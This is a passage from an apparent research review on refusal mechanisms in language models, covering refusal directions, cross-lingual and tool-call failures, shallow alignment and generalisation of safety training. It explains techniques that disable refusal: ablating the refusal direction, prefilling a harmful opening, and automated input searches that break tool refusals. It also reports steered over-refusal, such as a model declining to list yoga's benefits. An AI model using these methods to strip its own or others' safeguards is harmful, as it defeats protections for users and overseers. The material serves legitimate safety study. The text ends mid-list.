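Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, so that each request was a point on a graph. Two harmful requests give the points (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, −1) and (0, 1). The average harmful point is (4, 4) and the average harmless point is (1, 0). The *difference in means* is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one:

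$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (4,4) - (1,0) = (3,4)$$

The arrow has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. A request's score along that direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful requests score 5.4 and 5.8, and the harmless ones 0.4 and 0.8. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses scores of this kind to find which parts of an agent's context weaken refusal.

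A clear separation does not prove that the model uses the direction when it refuses. If the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones, for example, the direction might reflect length. Researchers therefore change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding the arrow to the harmless point (2, −1) moves it to (5, 3), where one of the harmful requests was. If the model then refuses the harmless request, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal. Researchers can also remove the direction, which sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on the direction. Both tests need a check that the model still answers ordinary questions normally, because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing.

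### One direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to estimate a candidate direction at every layer and every marker after the user's message, and kept the candidate that best controlled refusal without changing much else. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful requests and left scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics about the same. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

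Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that the direction may represent something other than refusal, such as danger. Their data could not show which it represents, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. When Gupta and colleagues tried the method on the five models from their tool-call experiment, refusal fell in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but rose in Qwen and Gemma. The way they chose the direction may explain part of the difference from Arditi and colleagues' results. They took it from the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested many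 candidates and kept the most effective. Of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, only Command-R had a direction that passed a check for side effects.

If a single direction controls refusal in every setting, a new language or a set of tools can weaken refusal only by lowering a request's score along that direction, and raising the score again should restore refusal. Gupta and colleagues found that raising the score for tool calls only partly restored refusal.

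### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions differently, by starting with a random arrow and adjusting it step by step until adding and removing it had the desired effects on refusal and little effect on anything else. They found whole regions of such arrows. In two dimensions, such a region would be a wedge in which every arrow controls refusal. They found regions with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, although some arrows worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

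A wedge of refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one such direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that stayed equally strong when they removed the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together reduced refusal further, which suggests that refusal has several partly separate causes. But they used the same example answers as targets throughout the search, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

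Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, professional advice and questions with missing information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

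Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The effects were similar partly because the directions were added so strongly that Gemma refused nearly everything. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from moral objections to terse expressions of confusion.

The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction estimated from a single category eliminated at most 14% in Gemma and 39% in Llama, although one eliminated 74% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a style or subject. All three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

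Some of the smaller directions seem to reflect how someone words a request. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after extra safety training. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and smaller ones tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. In one example, "divisive" and "ideologies" activated a direction that strengthened the dominant one, while "imagine" and "fictional" activated a direction that slightly weakened it. This could help explain why rewording a request changes the answer, but the interpretation of each small direction depends on which words activate it most.

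If refusal has several causes, a change of setting can weaken some and leave others intact, so refusal should transfer partially, and by different amounts in different models. A tool call might also rely on a different mixture of causes from a chat reply. This is consistent with Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that partly different neurons (individual units of the network) contribute to refusal in the two cases.

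### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The directions described so far come from activations just before the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also examined activations slightly earlier, at the last token of the user's message. To separate harm from refusal, the study used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the message, activations for the answered harmful requests tended to resemble those for other harmful requests. At the last marker before the answer, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. So the earlier activations seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model will refuse.

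The two positions give a *harmfulness direction* and a *refusal direction*. Adding either to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so to tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model usually answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

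The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. A push towards refusal should make the model more likely to answer "No", so the refusal direction could have changed the model's judgement of harm without changing its answer. A reader commenting on the team's LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal.

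Gupta and colleagues compared two directions measured just before the answer, one based on harmful and harmless requests and the other on refused and answered harmful requests. The directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86. This does not rule out a harm signal separate from refusal earlier on, because information about harm may already have fed into the decision by the point where they measured.

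If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could recognise a harmful request in Swahili, or one that requires a tool call, and still comply. The harmfulness signal should then transfer across languages and formats better than refusal does. Across subjects, refusal may transfer better, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between types of harm while refusal directions are more consistent. A detector trained to recognise harmful requests about weapons might therefore miss those about fraud.

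### The same direction in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction estimated in one language also controls refusal in others. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. Removing the English direction greatly increased the share of harmful requests that models answered in other languages. Removing directions estimated in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, typically raising the share close to 90% or higher. Adding a direction reduced the share to nearly zero in most languages.

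The direction transferred across languages, but the models were not equally safe in all of them. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3. In English, the two harmful requests score 5.4 and 5.8, so the model refuses both. If their Korean translations score 2.6 and 3.4, it refuses only one. The direction is the same in both languages, and removing it would stop the refusals in both, but the Korean requests activate it less strongly.

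Wang and colleagues found that most directions were nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests were less distinct outside English. They measured this distinction with a silhouette score, which is higher when points form tighter, better-separated groups.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Silhouette score | Gemma-2-9B: harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
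| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Gemma answers harmful requests more often in languages where its representations of harmful and harmless requests are less distinct. Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Its silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are, is lowest in German, where the model refuses reliably, and higher in Yoruba, where it rarely refuses. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba scores higher because its harmful requests form a tight group, even though that group is still close to the harmless ones. Weak separation is a plausible cause of the language gap, but the silhouette score is an unreliable measure of separation.

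Yoruba was also the exception when they added a refusal direction. Adding the English direction only reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after Ivanova removed each source language's refusal direction.

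| Source of the removed direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions transferred well, while the Bashkir one had almost no effect in English. This would be expected if the model seldom refuses in Bashkir, since comparing harmful with harmless requests would then reveal little about refusal. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any of the four languages. But removing the Tajik direction raised the share in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so that direction must overlap with whatever controls refusal there.

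Adding the English direction reduced the share of answers that weren't refusals to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. A direction learned in English may therefore be of limited help in the languages where it is most needed. Some of the remaining answers may be nonsense, because the measure counts anything that isn't a refusal. Ivanova also had the least confidence in the Bashkir translations.

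### The first few words

Researchers have also studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers began its answers with a refusal. The model had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could make it look safe just by changing the opening words of its answers.

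To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each position *k* of a harmful answer:

$$D_k = \sum_w p_k(w)\,\log\frac{p_k(w)}{q_k(w)}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to each possible next token *w*. If there are only two options and training raises the probability of a refusal word from 10% to 90%, the difference *D* is 1.76, while a change from 50% to 55% gives only 0.005. In both model families tested, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer, instead of letting the trained models write their own opening, raised their rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

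Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful continuations for a rater to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a mathematical argument that training barely changes later tokens because the earlier ones already largely determine them.

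Wang and colleagues found that an English refusal direction also controls refusal in Chinese and Thai. This is evidence against the idea that safety training taught only English openings, because refusals should then disappear in languages where they begin with other words. Explaining refusal by a direction is still closely related to explaining it by opening words, because Wang and colleagues chose their directions by the effect on the first token of the answer, using typical refusal words in each language.

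On this account, refusal should drop sharply for tool calls, because a call begins with structured text that has no place for an apology. Rodríguez and colleagues did find that refusal fell furthest when they told models to call the tools. Models that write out their reasoning first are harder to predict, because a refusal need not come in the opening words. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such reasoning disrupts simple attempts to steer refusal.

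Later research shows that the effect of safety training can extend beyond the first few words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. The resulting models suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as models trained in the standard way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and finds that the resulting changes spread across the assessment and peak near the decision.

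Even with ordinary training, a model's activations still carry information about harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through answers. The activations at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless content, and the distinction became clearer as the answer got longer. It was much weaker in the activations at the answer's ordinary words.

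## When refusal fails, has the model missed the harm or failed to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili, or makes a harmful tool call, may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and gone ahead anyway. Measurements inside open models suggest that information about harm usually survives a change of setting better than refusal does. But this information also weakens in low-resource languages, and some of the evidence that it survives comes from tests that were too easy.

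### Telling the failures apart

The two explanations predict different activations. If a model misses the harm, the harmful requests it answers should produce activations similar to those for harmless requests. If it detects the harm but doesn't act on it, the activations for the two kinds of request should remain distinct even when it refuses neither. Zhao and colleagues showed that the second case can occur, because harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in activation space.

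Researchers test this by scoring requests along a harmfulness direction and measuring how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

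Suppose three harmful requests score 2, 3 and 5, and three harmless ones score 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, all but 2 against 2.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A third explanation is that the model doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could recover the user's goal from 99.2% of English requests, but from 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger and commercial models reached 60.1% to 94.7%. The main studies of activations in low-resource languages used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so misunderstanding could account for some of the failures they found.

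### Harm that a model encodes but does not refuse

The best-known argument that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, using machine translation for all but English. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones.

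| Harmful requests refused (harmless in brackets) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may be even lower. People who checked 600 of these answers disagreed with the judge model on 45, and in 32 of those the judge had counted a refusal where they saw none.

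Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Removing this direction nearly eliminated refusal in those languages in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two models, so refusal in those languages depends on the direction. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. In several languages, the activations separated the requests well but the model rarely refused the harmful ones.

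The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, so the information could still be weaker than in English.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

A model can have a high AUROC and still refuse too few harmful requests, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones, not how high the scores are. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 4, which works well in English. In Amharic, three harmful requests score 2, 3 and 5, and three harmless ones score 0, 0.5 and 1. The AUROC is 1, but the model refuses only one of the three harmful requests. With a threshold of 1.5, it would refuse all three and none of the harmless ones.

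Aziz and colleagues found a downward shift of this kind in all three models. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but these languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. They also used the scores to classify requests as harmful or harmless. Thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked poorly in other languages, especially for Qwen and Llama, but one or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better one. So few examples could hardly have taught the classifier to recognise harm, so they mostly corrected the threshold for the shift in scores.

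### Harder harmless requests

The harmless requests in this experiment came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A request for a recipe differs from a request for a bomb in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm, so a direction that separates the two might reflect any of these differences. Length can also help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On a similar pair of sets, a classifier that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.688.

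*Hard negatives*, which are harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, remove many of these clues and so test whether a detector responds to meaning or only to wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained detectors on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher at least 82.9% of the time, so the detectors had learned more than the topic. But at their original thresholds they flagged between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless requests, along with at least 94.3% of the harmful ones, which made them unusable for deciding which requests to block.

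Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, used hard negatives, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to examine the dispute about languages. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to translations into nine other languages. The easy test used harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, which includes hard negatives.

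| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

For Qwen, the drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.003 in English and averaged 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than chance. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that easy tests, such as the one by Aziz and colleagues, cannot rule this out.

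### How strong is the reply?

At one point, Balani and Panda wrongly describe the 200 harmful prompts in their hard test as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". The prompts come from *XSTest*, for which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts and made 200 *unsafe* ones by slightly editing the safe ones, for example changing "Kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The mistake is probably only in the description, because Balani and Panda counted 200 prompts as harmful and 250 as harmless, which matches XSTest, and a classifier could hardly have reached 0.997 in English if both groups had been safe.

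Mistranslation is a more serious concern. Fifty of the safe prompts rely on words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A literal translation could turn such a prompt into a question about violence, or into nonsense. Balani and Panda used a fairly small translation model and checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this check, yet the drop in Telugu was five to ten times as large as in the other two. This is some evidence that mistranslation wasn't the cause. However, a word-for-word translation of an idiom can come back as the original English, so the check could miss the errors that matter most here.

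The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because both the harmful and the harmless requests change between the easy test and the hard one, so the change in harmless requests may not account for all of it. The classifier was also trained on the English versions of the same 450 prompts that it later scored in translation. This overlap could help it most in languages where the translations produce activations close to those of the English originals, which would exaggerate the difference between French and Amharic.

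Two models and nine languages are also too few to establish whether the drop comes from a language's resource level or from how much the tokenizer splits its words. Qwen's tokenizer produces 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, but only 1.07 in Mandarin. After Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality, resource level still predicted the drop in both models. Once they also controlled for word-splitting, resource level was no longer a significant predictor (*p* = 0.465 for Qwen and 0.261 for Aya). On its own, word-splitting correlated significantly with the drop in Aya but not in Qwen, and it was significant in neither model after they controlled for translation quality and resource level. Hindi is also evidence against word-splitting as the explanation, since Qwen's tokenizer splits it slightly more than Amharic but the drop was only 0.069. The two factors may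 be linked, because tokenizers tend to split a language more when they have learned from little text in it. Word-splitting could be one way a shortage of text weakens the signal.

Despite these weaknesses, the reply limits what Aziz and colleagues' result can support. Their diagnosis is strongest for blatantly harmful requests. If a model's activations distinguish requests for a bomb from requests for a recipe, the model has enough information to refuse the bomb requests, whether that information concerns harm or only a dangerous topic. For borderline requests, the same information may not be enough, and a model that acted on it would refuse many harmless requests. Balani and Panda did not measure refusal, so their experiment doesn't show how often models make either mistake.

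### How much of the English signal remains?

*Minionese* (2026) falls between the two positions. In three models, harmful and harmless requests remained well separated in the two best-resourced language groups, and less so from the third group onwards. Harm was still readable in all but the lowest-resource languages, where the study classified a small number of failures as failures to detect harm. Swahili had much worse separation and a much higher rate of unsafe answers than other languages in its group.

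*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a much greater loss. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains the literal and culturally adapted requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the study computed the arrow from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and measured how much of the English arrow it retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}}$$

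If the English arrow is (3, 4) and the Hausa one is (2, −1), the share retained is (3 × 2 − 4 × 1)/(3² + 4²) = 2/25, or 8%. So when the share is low, harmful and harmless requests may still differ in Hausa, but along a direction that the mechanism behind English refusals doesn't use.

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations the study reports. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For literal translations, six of the 12 values were negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones. Cultural adaptation made little difference to these figures.

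These results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that a direction from high-resource languages separated requests in both Amharic and Swahili in similar Llama and Qwen models. The two studies used different requests. Aziz and colleagues also pooled ten languages and chose the best layer for each model, while the LoDNA figures come from layer 16 in every model.

How closely refusal directions match across languages can depend heavily on the layer measured. In Ivanova's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where the English direction came from. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25. Low retention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the signal is missing from the model. The LoDNA study also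 describes its evidence as correlational and warns that heavy word-splitting, especially in Amharic, may distort the measurements.

One of its examples does suggest a failure to act. Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood what the user wanted. But it may still have missed that the request was harmful, and one answer can't show how common such failures are.

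### Harm stays readable when a model has tools

The evidence on tools comes from fairer comparisons, because the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones. Rodríguez and colleagues used AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. *Tool Specifications Matter* made its harmless requests by changing 400 harmful tool requests as little as possible. Both studies examined Llama-3.1-8B.

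| Llama-3.1-8B | Rodríguez and colleagues | *Tool Specifications Matter* |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in chat | 94.1% | 58% |
| Refusal with tools | 9.6% | 3% |
| AUROC in chat, using the chat direction | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| AUROC with tools, using a direction estimated with tools | 0.892 | 0.834 |
| AUROC with tools, using the chat direction | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Refusal almost disappeared in both studies, but the activations lost only part of their information about harm. Some of the apparent loss occurs because the direction that represents harm changes between chat and tool use. In the eight models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, and was lowest in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B. A direction from one setting still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.94.

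The format of the tool descriptions seems to matter more than their content. Developers normally write them in a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. When *Tool Specifications Matter* put the same information into plain text, the chat direction's AUROC in Llama rose from 0.740 to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with invented ones raised it only to 0.776. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The paper suggests that training on tool use teaches models to associate the structured format with taking action.

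### A higher bar for refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused less often with tools than in chat, even when the requests had similar harm scores. In chat, the models refused at almost any score within the range of harmful requests, whereas with tools they mostly complied until the score was high. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two formats differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was smaller among the requests with the highest scores. Tools also shifted the scores, but no more than they shifted activations along randomly chosen directions.

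This comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is uncertain because tools also change much else in the activations. The two settings also used different tests for refusal. A higher threshold for refusal still describes the data better than a loss of the harm signal does, because the models refuse many of the requests they represent as most harmful.

The harm score depends on partly different neurons in chat and in tool use. Rodríguez and colleagues identified one group of neurons that contributed more to the score with tools and another that contributed more in chat. They then disabled each group by replacing its activity with its average on harmless requests. In all seven models where the method applied, disabling the tool neurons lowered the harm score of tool requests more than disabling the chat neurons did, while disabling the chat neurons had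 the larger effect on chat requests. A similar test on attention components gave inconsistent results. The experiment measured harm scores, not refusals, so it doesn't show that separate neurons control refusal.

Refusals are also easier to break when the model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then ran an automated search for changes to the input that would overcome the refusal. Within the same number of steps, the search succeeded on 83% of requests with tools and none in chat for Llama-3.1-8B, and on 92% with tools and 25% in chat for Qwen3-8B. Tool refusals broke more often in all seven models tested, although the difference was small for Ministral-3-8B, whose chat refusals broke nearly as often.

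### Does restoring the signal restore refusal?

If a weak signal were the only problem, strengthening it should restore refusal. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the five models from their tool-call experiment. They estimated what they call a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it may reflect harm as much as refusal. Activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models. Within the tool setting, lower activation predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

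They then replaced each tool run's value along this direction with the value from the matching chat request, and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | Reversed by a safe call | Reversed by making no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

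In every model except Gemma, fewer than half of the unsafe calls disappeared, and Gemma's result is based on only about 40 unsafe calls. Of the calls the altered models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

Restoring the chat value may have helped Llama only slightly because the relevant signal lies along a different direction with tools. Llama's activation along the chat direction did not fall significantly with tools, but the chat and tool directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.21. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar value, 0.26, in the same model.

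*Tool Specifications Matter* had more success when it counteracted the specific shift that the structured format causes. This raised refusal in Llama-3.1-8B from 5% to 47.5%, which is evidence that the shift contributes to unsafe calls. But 45% of the harmful requests still led to a harmful call, and doubling the strength of the correction made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

Aziz and colleagues also found that models didn't refuse some requests flagged as harmful when they tried to repair refusal in low-resource languages. They used a classifier to flag harmful requests and added the harmfulness direction only for those. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but 52.1% of all the harmful requests were flagged and still not refused after the direction was added. By contrast, in 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures across the six low-resource languages, the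 classifier hadn't flagged the request. Models that fail equally often may therefore need different repairs.

### What the two sets of evidence support together

The language and tool experiments both fit a simple rule in which a model refuses when its harm score *s* exceeds a threshold τ. A low-resource language lowers *s*. Tools seem to raise τ, and in most of Gupta and colleagues' models they also lower *s*. Either change can greatly reduce refusal while harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. The best-supported conclusion that the two sets of studies share is that a model can comply with a harmful request despite detecting the harm.

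The rule doesn't explain every failure, since many remain after researchers raise the score. The score may measure only one of several directions that matter, or the part of the model that produces refusals may not respond to that direction in the new setting. A classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the classifier detects.

It remains plausible that models miss the harm in subtle requests in the lowest-resource languages. In Amharic, Qwen2.5-7B may both miss harm and fail to act on it. Its activations separate blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones with an AUROC of 0.977, yet it refuses only 4.4% of the harmful ones, which suggests a failure to act. When the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, the AUROC falls to 0.561, and the model may have almost no usable information about which requests to refuse.

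## Why does safety training not carry over, and what makes it carry over better?

Safety training fails to carry over partly because it covers far fewer situations than a model can handle. Training on more varied situations helps, and so does training on the reasons for a safe choice as well as the choice itself. But every remedy tested so far leaves some failures, and several make models refuse more harmless requests.

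### Capability spreads further than safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave the best-known explanation, *mismatched generalisation*, in *Jailbroken* (2023). Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model learns to read many languages, codes and formats, including some that its safety training did not cover. The model may answer harmful requests in these as it would any other request.

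This idea fits the finding that recent models became less safe in ciphers once they could write in them. But it doesn't predict how far safety training will carry over, or explain why the gap between English and Latvian was far smaller in a large Llama model than in a small one. It also fits poorly with Grok's higher rate of unsafe answers in English, which should have the most safety data.

A simpler explanation is that the training data lack examples from some settings, and adding those examples often closes the gap. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because safety training can also improve behaviour in languages and formats that it never included. Transfer depends on whether the examples teach something that the model applies beyond the settings they cover.

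### Is safe behaviour harder to generalise?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that doing a task safely is inherently harder to generalise than just doing it, because the safe way to act changes more sharply from one task to the next. An agent could therefore behave perfectly on its training tasks and still act unsafely on a new one.

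Slutzky and colleagues consider agents that learn by copying a teacher on some tasks and then face different tasks. One teacher takes account of safety, and the other ignores it. Safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn, so comparing rewards would be misleading. The researchers instead measure how far each agent's actions differ from those of its own teacher.

Their proof concerns a very simple agent that tries to hold a system steady. The system's state *x* is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. At each step the agent chooses an action *u*, a disturbance *w* interferes, and the state becomes

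$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

The fixed matrices *A*, *B* and *D* determine how the old state, the action and the disturbance affect the new state. At each step the agent also pays a penalty:

$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$$

The first part penalises departures from zero, and the second penalises effort. *R* is fixed, while *Q* defines the task by setting which departures matter most.

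The agent that ignores safety minimises its average penalty under random disturbances, while the safe agent minimises its penalty under the worst disturbances of a given total size. For both agents, an optimal action is the state multiplied by a task-dependent matrix *K*, so to handle new tasks an agent has to learn the rule that turns *Q* into *K*.

Slutzky and colleagues measure how sharply *K* can change using the rule's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in *K* to the change in *Q* that causes it. Suppose two tasks differ by 0.1, and the best *K* differs by 0.2 without safety and by 2 with it. An agent that reuses its old *K* on the new task will be ten times as far from the best *K* in the safe case. Earlier research links a larger constant to harder generalisation, and Slutzky and colleagues rely on that link without proving it for this setting.

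The proof makes three assumptions:

- The system settles quickly enough by itself, which limits the size of *A*.
- *A*, *B* and *D* are symmetric, and the order in which they and *R* are multiplied makes no difference. The problem can then be split into one-number problems with exact solutions.
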